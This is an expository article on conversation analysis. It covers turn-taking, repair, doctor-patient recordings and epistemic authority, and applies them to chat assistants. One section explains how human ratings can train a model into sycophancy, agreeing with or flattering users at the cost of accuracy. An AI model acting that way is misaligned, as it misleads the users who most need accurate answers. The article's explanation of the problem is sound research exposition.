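# Conversation analysis of control and epistemic authority in human-AI dialogue

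## What conversation analysis studies and how chat assistants produce their turns

Conversation analysis (CA) studies recordings of naturally occurring interaction, turn by turn, to find the practices by which people act and understand each other. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson founded it in California in the 1960s and early 1970s. Their successors have applied it to phone calls, medical visits, trials and news interviews, and more recently to chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, in which a language model replies to what a user types. Users ask these assistants for facts and advice, object to the answers and sometimes change their minds, as people do with doctors, teachers and friends. CA provides terms for describing how they do this.

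### Origins and evidence

Sacks began lecturing on conversation at UCLA in 1964 and sent copies of the lectures to anyone who asked. According to Heritage's survey of the field, *Conversation Analysis*, fewer than twenty CA papers had appeared when Sacks died in 1975. The field began to expand in the 1980s, and by 2020 annual publications had risen about fortyfold.

Conversation analysis began with the idea that people use talk to do things. If someone says that a vandal has just damaged their car, the remark could be a complaint, a request for help or an excuse for being late. The listener has to decide which on the spot, because each calls for a different reply. Philosophers of language at the time also studied such actions, but they reasoned from invented sentences. Sacks objected that invented examples can only contain what an audience already finds reasonable, whereas close observation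 turns up things nobody would have thought to invent.

Conversation analysts therefore insist on recordings. Schegloff and Sacks's *Opening up Closings*, a 1973 paper on how people end conversations, used audiotapes and transcripts of talk that no researcher had set up by experiment or interview. Analysts and their sceptical colleagues can replay a tape, which Sacks called "a tremendous control on seeing whether one is learning anything". Jefferson devised the notation for the transcripts, which marks silences in tenths of a second, overlapping speech, stretched sounds, in-breaths and cut-off words.

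Analysts use the transcripts to collect cases of a single practice, such as starting a reply with "well". They check that the practice recurs, has a particular place in the talk and makes a difference there. *Conversation Analysis*, a primer for medical researchers from the US National Institutes of Health, gives a simple example. If putting a name at the start of a question selects who should answer, the person named should normally speak next, and when somebody else does, there should be some sign of difficulty in the talk.

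The most distinctive evidence in conversation analysis is how the next speaker treats the previous turn. In a recording Heritage uses, a British community nurse visits a new mother and remarks that the baby, who is chewing on something, is enjoying it. The father agrees. The mother replies that the baby isn't hungry, because he has just had his bottle. Her answer shows that she heard the remark as a possible criticism of her care, and the analyst can say so without guessing at her state of mind. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), called this a "proof procedure", because speakers have to show each other how they understood the last turn, and the analyst can observe this too. "Proof" is a strong word, since the mother's reply is good evidence of how she took the remark but much weaker evidence of what the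 nurse meant.

Sacks generally opposed coding schemes and experiments because he thought they build in what the researcher expects to find. Analysts have since started using statistics and experiments alongside close reading. His concern still applies to much research on chat assistants, in which researchers sort thousands of chats into categories they chose beforehand.

### The basic terms in one exchange

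The following invented exchange can illustrate the terms of conversation analysis, though by Sacks's standard it is not evidence. Ana asks Ben, "The pharmacy on Mill Street closes at six, doesn't it?" Ben is silent for 0.7 seconds and then says, "Well, it used to, but I think it's eight now." Ana says, "Eight?" Ben says, "On weekdays, I mean. I was in there at seven yesterday." Ana says, "Oh, good. I'll go after work."

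A turn is what one speaker says before another takes over, so this exchange has five. Ana's question and Ben's answer form an adjacency pair, which is two turns by different speakers, in a fixed order, where the first makes a particular type of reply due. Greetings also work this way, as do offers and their acceptances or refusals. Schegloff and Sacks's basic rule is that once a speaker has recognisably asked a question, that speaker should stop and the other should answer. This obligation is easiest to see when someone fails to meet it. If Ben had said nothing, Ana could have asked again, complained, or concluded that he was being rude. A sequence is a run of turns tied together by an action and its response, and here it includes all five turns.

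A third turn is where the person who began a sequence reacts to the response. Ben's answer shows Ana how he took her question, but Ben cannot yet tell whether he took it correctly. If Ana had been hinting that he should go to the pharmacy for her, she could now say so. Her "Oh, good" tells him that she wanted the closing time and that he has supplied it. Heritage calls this a three-step model, because only after the third step do both parties know that they share an understanding. (In this exchange Ana's "Eight?" postpones that step by two turns.)

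Ana invites a yes with "doesn't it?", but Ben disagrees. He answers late, starts with "well", concedes that she used to be right and adds "I think". Agreement usually comes at once and plainly, while disagreement and refusal tend to be delayed, softened and explained. Analysts call this pattern the preference for agreement. Heritage cites experiments in which listeners began to expect an unwelcome reply after about 0.7 seconds of silence. The term "preference" misleads many newcomers because it refers to a pattern in talk rather than to what the speaker wants. One piece of evidence for this reading is that people disagree promptly when someone criticizes themselves, since disagreeing is then the friendly response.

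Ana's "Eight?" starts a repair. Repair is the set of practices speakers use to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), chose the word over "correction" because many of the repairs on their tapes did not correct an error. Speakers searched for a forgotten name or replaced a word that nobody would have heard as wrong, and many audible mistakes passed without comment. The paper distinguishes between who starts a repair and who completes it. Speakers mostly fix their own talk, usually before the turn is over. A listener who notices trouble typically waits for the turn to end, then asks "Huh?" or "Who?" or repeats the puzzling word, leaving the speaker to fix it.

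*Miscommunication in Doctor–Patient Communication* (McCabe and Healey, 2018) quotes a psychiatric patient who asks the same kind of question as Ana. A doctor says that something is a possible side effect, the patient asks, "Side effect?", and the doctor names the drug. In a study of patients with schizophrenia, McCabe and Healey found that those who asked for this kind of clarification more often were more likely to be keeping to their treatment six months later. The result held after adjustment for how ill the patients were, how long the visit lasted and how much they talked. It does not establish that asking for clarification causes people to take their medicine because, as McCabe and Healey acknowledge, patients who are more engaged in their treatment may do more of both.

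"Eight?" could mean that Ana didn't catch the word or that she doubts it. Ben addresses both possibilities by narrowing his claim to weekdays and saying how he knows. In doing so, he accepts that he is accountable, meaning answerable for what he says. People hold one another accountable for claims, silences and misunderstandings, and they often give reasons before anyone asks.

### Institutional talk, and who directs and who knows

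In institutional talk, unlike talk between friends like Ana and Ben, at least one party acts in a professional or official role, as in a clinic, a court or a helpline. Antaki notes in *Analysing Talk In Interaction*, a lecture course at Loughborough University, that the role is usually paid, but the definition also covers, for example, people running a hobby club's annual meeting. Heritage lists three features that such talk normally has. The parties pursue goals tied to their roles, there are limits on what counts as an acceptable contribution, and they draw inferences particular to the setting. For example, "Do you drink?" is a screening question from a doctor but may be an invitation from a colleague. Location alone does not make talk institutional, since doctors and patients also chat about their holidays. Heritage describes the three features as typical and does not claim that they draw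 a sharp boundary.

Institutions often change who gets to speak and when. Sacks and colleagues showed that in ordinary conversation, speakers settle who speaks next one turn at a time. A formal debate fixes the whole order in advance. Meetings fall in between. The chair has the right to speak first and after each other speaker, and can use each of those turns to choose who speaks next. The chair therefore has a good deal of control over the direction of a meeting, even without contributing to the substance of the discussion.

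That example shows that the person who directs an exchange need not be the one the parties treat as knowing. Ana directs her exchange with Ben throughout, by picking the topic, querying the answer and deciding to go after work, but she treats Ben as the one who knows. Similarly, in a clinic the doctor may ask nearly all the questions while the patient remains the authority on where it hurts. Heritage lists the management of knowledge and the right to direct others as separate domains of research. Epistemic authority is the recognised right to be the one who knows and says what is so on a matter, and deontic authority is the recognised right to decide what will be done.

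The same separation applies to chat assistants. Steering, in what follows, means an assistant's move that proposes what the conversation or the user should do next, such as an offer at the end of a reply to draft a letter of complaint. A user may ignore every such offer and still believe whatever the assistant says about consumer law. Another user may follow its plan for the afternoon while disputing its facts. Evidence about one kind of influence is therefore poor evidence about the other. (How certain a speaker sounds, and how much the other party takes that speaker to know, are different again.)

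### How an assistant produces a turn

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the turn.

The model continues a text that is longer than what the user sees. This text normally opens with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the company that runs the service and may set the assistant's name, its tone, the subjects it should avoid and whether it should offer further help. Users usually don't see the system prompt, though some companies publish theirs. The dialogue so far comes next, with markers showing which party produced which part, followed by the user's latest message. Some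 products also insert search results or notes saved from earlier chats. Many current models generate intermediate reasoning before the visible reply, and the interface may hide or summarise that reasoning.

An assistant produces each reply from text that includes its own earlier claims, the user's objections and any apologies, so an early mistake can shape everything after it. In a very long chat, the software may drop or condense older parts of that text. Transcripts saved by users rarely include the system prompt, so if an assistant ends every reply with a question, a reader often can't tell from the dialogue alone whether the company told it to or the habit came from training.

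Timing also mostly stops being useful as evidence in a typed chat, where the user and the assistant take turns sending messages. The user can stop a reply halfway but cannot murmur "mm hm" during it, and a pause before the assistant's answer reflects computing time and network speed. Ben's pause of seven-tenths of a second warned Ana that a disagreement was coming, but the same delay from a chat assistant does not, so the analyst has to rely on wording and order. Whether terms such as accountability properly apply to a program is a separate dispute.

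### Human ratings and sycophancy

A model that has only learned to continue text from books and the internet makes a poor assistant. For example, it may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good replies and then, in part, on human ratings. In a common version, raters see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people will favour. They then adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its replies higher. Training also uses ratings by other AI models and tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

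Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its replies less accurate. Ratings can reward it without anyone intending it. For example, a rater might believe, like Ana, that the pharmacy closes at six, and compare a reply that confirms this with one that says eight. A rater who doesn't check may well prefer the confirmation because it seems correct and pleasant, and the record of that choice doesn't show when the pharmacy really closes. Raters can also mistakenly prefer a reply that praises a weak essay to one that criticises it. The risk is greatest where checking is slow or needs expertise, which is also where users most need an accurate answer.

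Training can enlarge a small bias of this kind. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply in 60 of every 100 pairs, odds of 1.5 to 1. In the usual reward model, these odds equal e (about 2.718) raised to the difference between the two replies' scores, so the agreeing reply scores about 0.4 higher. The assistant is then trained to produce higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from the model's earlier behaviour. In the idealised solution, this training multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by e raised to the power of the score difference divided by the penalty's weight. With a weight of 0.1, that factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that had been equally likely to give either reply would now agree about 98 times in 100, although the raters preferred the agreeing reply only 60 times in 100.

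This arithmetic simplifies real training, in which raters often check answers, many dislike flattery, and developers can tell raters to put accuracy first or train models directly against sycophancy. The arithmetic shows how sycophancy can arise, but only tests of particular models can establish how strong it is.

Sycophancy in chat assistants differs from the preference for agreement in human conversation, which affects how and when people disagree but doesn't stop them from disagreeing. A sycophantic assistant would have told Ana that the pharmacy closes at six. Ben hesitated, said "well" and acknowledged that she had once been right, but he still told her that it closes at eight.

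## How professionals steer talk: recordings from clinics and other institutions

A visit to a family doctor usually goes through the same phases. The patient says what is wrong, the doctor asks questions and examines the patient, and then the doctor gives a diagnosis and recommends treatment before they say goodbye. In each phase, doctors have ways of settling what they and the patient talk about next, and patients have ways of getting around this. Conversation analysts have recorded such visits since the 1970s. Barnes and Woods (2024), in *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, reviewed 177 of the resulting studies. The recorded talk was in 17 languages, but 121 of the studies came from the United States or Britain. Barnes and Woods did not grade the studies for quality, and several analyse a single visit.

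### The opening question

The doctor's first question affects how much the patient says. Barnes and Woods trace this line of work to Christian Heath, who found in British recordings from the 1970s that doctors open a visit about a new problem with something like "How can I help?" and a return visit with something like "How are you doing?" Heritage and Robinson later found that US patients with a new problem described it at greater length when asked a general question ("What can I do for you today?") than when asked only to confirm a symptom ("Sore throat, huh?"). Patients asked the general question also rated the doctor's communication more highly afterwards. Korean doctors mostly ask where it hurts, so patients give a shorter account and history-taking starts sooner.

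Doctors can also open by announcing the topic themselves. In a British study of home visits to people with dementia, doctors began by stating why they had come, based on notes from a carer's phone call. All of these openings ran into problems. In the example Barnes and Woods reprint, the patient does not accept the stated reason for the visit.

Even a general question usually brings out only one problem, and many patients come with more. Robinson, Tate and Heritage (2016), in *Agenda-setting revisited*, coded videos of 407 American visits to see whether doctors asked about other problems. They did in 131 visits, just under a third, and 34 of the 85 doctors never did. Medical educators advise asking straight after the patient describes the main problem, but only three of the 131 questions came at that point. Most came during the diagnosis and treatment phase or on the way out.

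Patients were more likely to raise something when doctors asked about other concerns before finishing the history (11 of 22 visits) than when doctors asked later (12 of 51). Doctors used wording like "Do you have any questions?" in 58 visits, nearly always late, and no patient replied with a new medical problem. The early group is small, and the doctors chose when and how to ask, so those who asked early may have differed in other ways.

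### "Something else" and "anything else"

An experiment can separate the effect of a question's wording from the effect of the doctor's habits. Textbooks recommend the question "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" English speakers use "any" mostly in negative sentences ("I don't have any pain") and "some" mostly in positive ones ("I have some pain"), so a question with "any" may slightly encourage a no.

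Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, tested this with 20 family doctors and 224 patients in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania. Before the visit, patients listed the concerns they wanted to raise. Each doctor saw four patients as usual, watched a training video, and then saw about seven more. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to ask these later patients either the textbook question or the same question with "something" in place of "anything". Doctors were to ask it after the patient had described the main problem.

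The "something" question eliminated 78 per cent of unmet concerns, meaning those that patients had listed but the visit did not address. The results of the "anything" question did not differ significantly from those of usual practice (p = 0.122), and neither question made visits longer. *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary of the trial, reports that among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90 per cent of those asked about "something else" said yes, compared with 53 per cent of those asked about "anything else". In the usual visits, 37 per cent of patients with more than one concern left with a nontrivial concern unmet.

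This is a large effect for one word. But only about ten doctors tried each wording, and with so few visits, a modest benefit from "anything else" could have gone undetected.

A British trial found no such difference. Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, recruited 21 general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) and 320 patients in the south of England. One group of GPs asked "Are there any other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?", another asked the same question with "some" instead of "any", and a third consulted as usual. Patients discussed about the same number of concerns in all three groups. There was little room for improvement, because only nine of the 252 patients with complete answers said they had left without raising everything they had planned to. In visits without the trial question, patients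 brought up a further concern unprompted in 51 per cent of cases.

The two trials are also hard to compare. "Are there some other concerns" is less natural English than "Is there something else", and the British researchers relied on patients' reports of what they had discussed. The British trial was a feasibility study and gave only descriptive statistics. The American finding may hold mainly where patients tend to hold back concerns. Leydon and colleagues conclude that the timing of the question may matter more than the choice of word, which fits the American recordings of ordinary visits.

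Robinson and Heritage (2016), in *How patients understand physicians' solicitations of additional concerns*, studied 144 American visits and found that both wordings bias answers away from conditions a doctor has already diagnosed. A patient with long-standing diabetes and a sore throat may therefore say no when asked about "other concerns" while still worrying about the diabetes.

### Taking the history

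During history-taking, the doctor asks nearly all the questions. Lian, Nettleton and colleagues (2021), in *Modes of Interaction in Naturally Occurring Medical Encounters With General Practitioners*, coded 212 English consultations and counted 1,984 direct questions from GPs about current symptoms. Only 436 were open questions, such as "So when you're at home how are you feeling?" Another 508 called for a yes or no, and 1,040 suggested answers for the patient to confirm, reject or choose from. In the ten visits the researchers studied closely, the first run of questions lasted up to nine minutes. One 70-year-old woman answered 21 questions at the start and did not ask about her blood tests until nearly 11 minutes into the visit, when less than a minute remained.

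Each question sets what the answer should be about, and once the patient has answered, the turn comes back to the doctor, who can ask another question. A patient who wants to talk about something else has to fit it into an answer, interrupt or wait.

Many of the questions also make one answer easier than the other. "Any fevers?" and "Any blood?", both from the English recordings, make it easier to answer no, which is the healthy answer. Heritage has described the same habit among British health visitors, the community nurses who call on new mothers. They tend to word routine questions as if the birth and the baby were normal, so the mother need only agree. They have good reason to, since asking what had gone wrong with the birth would alarm a mother for whom nothing had. But a mother who did have a difficult birth has to contradict the nurse to say so.

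Barnes and Woods describe a British study by Ford and colleagues, who found that doctors' questions about suicide risk also tended to favour a "no problem" answer. This makes it harder for patients to disclose suicidal thoughts, the subject on which a false "no" matters most. Patients do still give the harder answer to questions like these. In a consultation quoted in *Agenda Setting in Outpatient Consultation of Older Adults With Long-COVID*, a doctor greets a patient with "Everything's good?" and the patient replies, "I wish."

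Patients also say more than the question asks for. When a British doctor asked a woman with "excruciating" hip pain whether she had taken anything for it, she began with "no", changed it to "well yeah" and described treatments that had failed. Her longer answer showed, as a bare yes would not have, that she had tried to cope before coming. Patients often hold back about drinking and smoking, where the doctor depends on what they choose to reveal. Finnish patients tended to portray their drinking as normal without giving amounts, and doctors had to ask again.

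### Giving the diagnosis

Heath found that British doctors in the 1970s and 1980s delivered most diagnoses as flat statements of fact. Patients said little or nothing in reply, even when they had the opportunity, which Heath described as "extraordinary passivity". They said more when the doctor sounded unsure or when the diagnosis clashed with an idea of their own. Barnes and Woods report that even then, patients treated the doctor's opinion as the expert one.

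Anssi Peräkylä found more variation in Finnish recordings from the 1990s. Most diagnoses were still plain assertions, but doctors usually made these right after the physical examination, when the patient had just watched them gather the evidence. If some time had passed, or if the doctor was uncertain or disagreed with the patient, the doctor described more of the evidence. A doctor might say "That's bronchitis" while putting the stethoscope down, but ten minutes later would be more likely to mention the sounds in the chest.

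Patients replied at greater length when doctors explained the grounds for a diagnosis. One likely reason is that many patients can dispute the grounds, for example by saying that the pain isn't where the doctor thinks it is, while few can dispute the name of a disease. In Chinese recordings, Wu found patients resisting a diagnosis by disputing the doctor's description of their symptoms.

The silence Heath recorded may not show deference, because a patient who says nothing after a diagnosis may be waiting to hear what the doctor will do about the problem. Stivers, Heritage and colleagues (2017) note in *Treatment Recommendations as Actions* that doctors rarely require or invite patients to accept a diagnosis, and typically go on to treatment without a response.

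Heritage and McArthur found that American doctors, in visits recorded between 2003 and 2005, stated a diagnosis only about half the time and hedged more often than they asserted. Barnes and Woods interpret this series of studies as showing that doctors have come to express more uncertainty and give more reasons for their conclusions over the years. They may be right, but the older recordings are British, the middle ones Finnish and the later ones American, so the difference could be due to country as much as period.

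Patients often suggest a diagnosis of their own, but cautiously. They phrase it as a question, or mention a heart problem while saying they probably don't have one. This protects them from looking foolish, but it also makes the idea easy for the doctor to ignore. Some doctors return to it later. A Dutch patient said at the start of a visit that it might be "something like a cold", and after the examination the doctor explained why the findings ruled out a respiratory infection.

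### Recommending treatment

Doctors do wait for an answer when they recommend treatment, because the patient will decide whether to take the medicine. Stivers and colleagues collected 697 recommendations of new medicines, 304 from clinics in Southern California and 393 from England. (Their method section gives the two totals the other way round, but their percentages only fit this way.) They sorted the recommendations into five forms:

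| Form | Example from the recordings | Who decides, as the doctor puts it | US share | English share | Patients resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouncement | "I'm going to start you on Bactrim" | The doctor, who has already decided | 65% | 29% | 11% |
| Suggestion | "You could try Claritin for that" | The patient | 21% | 24% | 13% |
| Proposal | "Why don't we put you on the plain Allegra" | Doctor and patient together | 4% | 16% | 30% |
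| Offer | "Would you like me to give you a stronger pain killer" | The patient, whose wish it is | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Assertion | "Muscle relaxants are a very good choice in this type of pain" | Left open | 5% | 16% | About as often as pronouncements |

A doctor who makes a pronouncement claims both to know what is best and to decide. A doctor who makes a suggestion still claims to know but leaves the decision to the patient, so a single sentence can claim one kind of authority without the other. Doctors mostly made proposals when they were unsure of the diagnosis or of whether the drug would work. An offer presents the medicine as something the patient wants, even if the doctor thought of it.

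An assertion states that a treatment helps and leaves the patient to infer the recommendation, which the patient may not do. Toerien (2018), in *Deferring the decision point*, found that patients in British neurology clinics overwhelmingly took such statements only as information. The family doctors' patients were more likely to treat them as advice, responding to 78 per cent of assertions compared with 87 per cent of other forms of recommendation.

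Patients resisted pronouncements less often than proposals, as the last column of the table shows, but this may reflect when doctors use each one. Stivers and colleagues point out that doctors may keep pronouncements for treatments they expect patients to accept, and use proposals when the case for the drug is weaker. The figures for suggestions also count against a simple effect of authority, because suggestions leave the choice with the patient, yet patients resisted them hardly more often than pronouncements. "Resisted" also covers very different acts. Saying no to "You want some cough medicine too?" is a much smaller thing than refusing a drug that the doctor has already decided on.

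The gap between the two countries remained after the researchers allowed for the type of drug and illness. They suggest several explanations, including a stronger culture of shared decision-making in England and a greater American readiness to take prescription drugs. *Closing the deal* (Bergen, Stivers and colleagues, 2018) compared patients in the two countries. According to Barnes and Woods, American patients were more likely to negotiate for a prescription and British patients more likely to resist one. English doctors may be more tentative because they expect more reluctance.

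### What patients' resistance changes

Patients can resist a recommendation without saying anything. Doctors rarely move to end a visit until the patient has accepted the treatment, so a patient's silence delays the end of the visit. *Conversation Analysis of Clients' Active Resistance to Veterinarians' Proposals* (MacMartin, Wheat and Coe, 2023) cites findings from human medicine that two seconds without a reply can be enough for a doctor to revise the recommendation. In other cases the doctor repeats it or adds a reason.

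Open resistance can change the treatment. In a Chinese children's clinic, a mother turned down oral antibiotics because her child had already tried them. The doctor told her the child had been taking too few tablets. After two seconds of silence, the mother said she would prefer an intravenous infusion, and the doctor offered one.

A Californian patient with a cold had less success. She accepted cough medicine and then asked for an antibiotic, either ampicillin or amoxicillin. The doctor refused, saying she had cold symptoms. A little later he mentioned a decongestant, this time in the cautious form of an assertion, and she accepted it. Her request seems to have affected how he made this second recommendation.

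In *Non-antibiotic treatment recommendations*, Stivers (2005) studied 309 cases from American children's clinics in which doctors recommended something other than antibiotics. Some recommended a treatment ("I'm gonna give her some cough medicine") and others recommended against one ("She doesn't need any antibiotics"). Parents resisted more often when the doctor recommended against a treatment. A parent who hears only what the child will not get has been offered no help. Doctors who want to avoid needless antibiotics may therefore do better to begin with what will relieve the symptoms, though the study compared recordings and did not assign doctors a wording.

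### Summarising and closing

A summary can settle what the next topic will be. Suppose a patient has mentioned headaches, poor sleep and trouble at work, and the doctor says, "So the headaches are the main thing." The easiest reply is yes, and then the talk will be about headaches. The doctor has chosen the topic with the patient's agreement, and a patient who wants to talk about work must first correct the doctor. Summaries can show that the doctor is listening, and medical educators recommend them for that reason, but Barnes and Woods also report Dutch evidence that summarising can get in the way of what the patient might have said next.

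Near the end of a visit, doctors summarise the treatment or the plan, as in "So, the penicillin, one pill four times a day." The patient confirms, and both can prepare to leave. Gafaranga and Britten found that British doctors used such summaries even when the patient had not helped make the plan. In a transcript, the patient's "yes" can look like a shared decision when it only confirms that the patient has understood the instructions.

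Doctors may also ask a last question, such as "Any other concerns?" Robinson found that American doctors often asked it while typing or without looking at the patient, and sometimes while standing up. The word "any" already favors the answer "no", and a doctor who is standing up shows even more clearly that the visit is over.

Some patients still raise a new problem at this point, and whether it gets addressed depends on the doctor. In one set of Danish recordings, the doctors dealt with every additional concern patients raised. In Korean recordings, patients seldom raised new concerns, and when they did, the doctors kept moving to end the visit.

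### At the vet's

Veterinary clinics make a useful contrast because the client knows much that the professional needs to know. Even a vet who understands nutrition relies on the owner to know what the cat will eat. In 284 recorded appointments in Ontario, MacMartin and colleagues found 42 proposals by vets for a long-term change to a pet's diet. Clients actively resisted 23 of them.

Clients said, for instance, that the animal wouldn't like the food, that they couldn't feed one pet separately from the others, or that they were already doing something equivalent. Vets backed down more often when the objection concerned the animal or the household than when the client lacked medical knowledge. The vets had also worded their proposals cautiously. In an earlier analysis, the researchers found that only 4 per cent of the proposals took the form "I would recommend", while a quarter described options,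 as in "There are also special diets".

Clients resisted more than half of the vets' proposals, well above the rate for any form of medicine recommendation in Stivers's recordings. The comparison is loose, since permanently changing an animal's diet may be harder for a household than giving a new medicine. According to MacMartin and colleagues, clients resisted when vets made a proposal without first finding out what the animal ate, asking for the client's views or explaining the benefits. These vets might have had more influence if they had asked more questions first.

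### Whether the person asking has the power

Lian and colleagues treat questions as a "rough index" of power in medical visits. They argue that doctors who ask nearly all the questions keep patients to brief answers and frame the patients' problems in medical terms from the start. The long runs of closed questions support this, as does the fact that one woman waited until the last minute to ask about her blood tests.

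However, the count leaves out much of what patients do. Lian and colleagues counted only direct questions, and they acknowledge that patients often ask indirectly, for example by saying "I do not understand". They also found stretches of talk that patients led by starting to tell a story. West counted requests for confirmation or clarification in American visits and found that doctors and patients made them about equally often.

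Questions also give the person asking them more control in some institutions than in others. A lawyer cross-examining a witness often knows the answer already and can ask the judge to order a reply. A family doctor usually asks because only the patient knows, and cannot compel an answer. A television interviewer asks the questions, but a government minister being interviewed may have far more power and can decline to answer.

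The 2007 trial is the clearest evidence against measuring power by counting questions. Doctors who asked "Is there something else you want to address in the visit today?" asked one more question than before, and their patients got more of their own concerns into the visit. The extra question gave patients a turn to choose the topic. An offer such as "Would you like me to give you a stronger pain killer" is also a question that leaves a choice to the patient. A question's effect on the patient depends on whether it asks for a detail the doctor needs or for something the patient wants to bring up.

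A doctor's control may also help the patient. People go to doctors for their medical knowledge, and a doctor who didn't lead the history-taking might miss a serious illness. The doctor who refused the Californian patient ampicillin probably spared her the side effects of a useless drug, since antibiotics do not cure colds. The Chinese mother got the infusion she wanted for her child, but the recording cannot show whether it helped.

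## How speakers claim and yield the right to know

A doctor who says "That's bronchitis" and a patient who says "It might be a cold" are both suggesting a diagnosis, but only the doctor sounds entitled to give one. Conversation analysts study how speakers claim, grant and dispute that entitlement, a topic they call epistemics. Much of the theory comes from John Heritage, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles.

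### Status and stance

In *Epistemic Status*, Heritage (2026) calls the things people know better than whoever they are talking to their territories of knowledge. Some belong to one person, such as memories, hopes and a pet's habits. Others belong to a profession, or to two people who lived through the same earthquake. A person's epistemic status is how much the parties think that person knows, and is entitled to know, about a subject compared with the other party. Analysts write K+ for the party who knows more and K− for the party who knows less. Status depends on the subject, so a doctor may be K+ about an antibiotic and K− about how the patient slept.

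A speaker can have knowledge without the right to claim it. Patients often know a good deal about their own illness but, as Heritage notes in *Epistemics* (2026), may be unable to speak about it with any authority in the doctor's office.

Epistemic stance is how knowing or certain a speaker sounds in a particular turn. A plain statement usually conveys knowledge and a question usually conveys ignorance, with many shades in between, such as "He may have robbed the bank". Speakers normally match their stance to their status, and recordings show them adjusting their wording to do so. In a phone call from Heritage's *Epistemic Stance* (2026), Leslie tells Hal that she rang him the night before. She begins, "But you were-", breaks off and asks, "were you out?" She had started to state where Hal was, which he knows and she doesn't, so she turned the statement into a question. In another call, a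 man reporting a traffic accident to the emergency services weakens his claim twice, saying first that the people involved are not injured, then that they don't look injured, and finally that they say they're fine.

Stance and status do not always match. Teachers, lawyers and news interviewers ask questions they already know the answers to. Sometimes only the third turn shows this. Suppose A asks the time and B says, "Three fifteen." If A replies, "Oh, thank you", A is treating the answer as news, but "That's right. Well done!" shows that A was testing B.

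### When a statement works as a question

The linguist William Labov and the social work researcher David Fanshel observed in 1977 that a statement about something only the listener knows usually works as a question. In one recording, Emma phones her friend Nancy and says, "Your line's been busy." Emma knows only that she couldn't get through, while Nancy knows why. Without being asked, Nancy explains that her father's wife called, and that she always talks for a long time on those calls because her father's wife can afford it.

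Heritage (2012), in *Epistemics in action*, makes the general claim that whether listeners hear a turn as asking or telling depends on who they think knows, and that this overrides the grammar of the sentence. *Epistemic status and the recognizability of social actions* (Lindwall, Lymer and Ivarsson, 2016) discusses an invented example from the conversation analyst Jack Sidnell. If a woman who has just woken up says "It's raining" on the phone to a friend in the park, the friend may well hear a question. If the woman is in the park and the friend is indoors, the friend will probably hear news.

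Heritage set out the pattern for several kinds of sentence. The examples in this shortened version of his table are invented:

| Form | Example | If the speaker is the one who knows | If the listener is the one who knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | "The shop is shut." | Gives information | Asks for confirmation |
| Statement with a tag question | "The shop is shut, isn't it?" | Seeks support for a claim | Asks for confirmation |
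| Negative question | "Isn't the shop shut?" | Asserts that it is shut | Asks whether it is shut |
| Ordinary question | "Is the shop shut?" | Tests the listener, makes a rhetorical point or leads up to some news | Asks for information |

Grammar is still a fairly reliable guide, according to *Action formation and its epistemic (and other) backgrounds* (Heritage, 2013), because stance and status usually agree. Heritage's claim is about what happens when they conflict.

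Heritage also argues from the speed of conversation. People start planning a reply while the other person is still talking, so they have to work out early whether a question is coming. Yet 314 of the languages in one worldwide survey put the particle that marks a yes-or-no question at the end of the sentence, too late to help. He suggests that listeners get an earlier clue from their sense of who knows what. This is plausible, but he infers it from the timing, which does not show that listeners use the clue.

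### Agreeing, and on whose terms

Two people can agree about something and still compete over who has the better right to judge it. Heritage and Raymond (2005), in *The terms of agreement*, studied this in assessments, turns that evaluate something, such as "She's a lovely baby." Whoever gives the first assessment implies a right to judge, and a second speaker who agrees may seem only to be going along. First speakers with less right to judge therefore tend to weaken their assessments with a tag question ("isn't she?") or a phrase such as "I think" or "she seems". Second speakers with more right can agree in a way that shows they already held the opinion.

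In one of their recordings, two neighbours, Jenny and Vera, talk about a young family. Vera is the grandmother. Jenny says, "I bet they're proud of the family." By saying "I bet", she presents this as a guess about other people's feelings. Vera says "yes" just as Jenny begins, too early to be replying to the guess.

Jenny then gives the first assessment: "They're a lovely family now, aren't they." The tag question "aren't they" leaves it to Vera to confirm the judgment. Without it, Jenny would be passing judgment on Vera's family to Vera's face.

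Vera murmurs "mm" while Jenny is still speaking, then says "They are, yes" as Jenny reaches her last word. A plain "yes" would have answered the tag question. By putting "they are" first, Vera confirms the assessment before she answers the question, as someone might who had thought so all along. Heritage and Raymond treat this order as a way for second speakers to claim the better right to judge. Jenny says "yes", Vera repeats it, and Jenny adds that all they need now is a little girl.

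The two women never disagree, and a reader could easily take "they are, yes" for a longer way of saying "yes". Analysts can't tell from one exchange whether the order matters, so they have to compare many similar cases. Jenny's last remark also complicates the analysis, because she gives an opinion about what Vera's family needs without a tag question or "I think". People with less right to judge do not mark that lesser right in every turn.

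According to Heritage (2026), in *Epistemic Authority*, a tag question weakens a first assessment but strengthens a second one. Suppose Jenny had said, "Tom's a little terror", and Vera had replied, "He is, isn't he?" Vera's tag would have called on Jenny to agree with her, as though Vera had raised the subject. A researcher who counts every tag question as a sign of uncertainty will therefore misclassify those that strengthen an assessment. Raymond, Clift and Heritage found that speakers also express authority by repeating a name or noun where a pronoun would do. Vera would sound more like the authority on her grandson if she said, "Tom is a terror."

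In Heritage's definition, a speaker has epistemic authority only when their better right to know is settled and the other party regards it as legitimate. Vera has this authority because she is the grandmother. Other people have it from long practice at a skill such as diamond cutting, or from belonging to a profession that controls its own training. Professional authority can conflict with people's authority over their own experience, as often happens in clinics.

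### The right to decide

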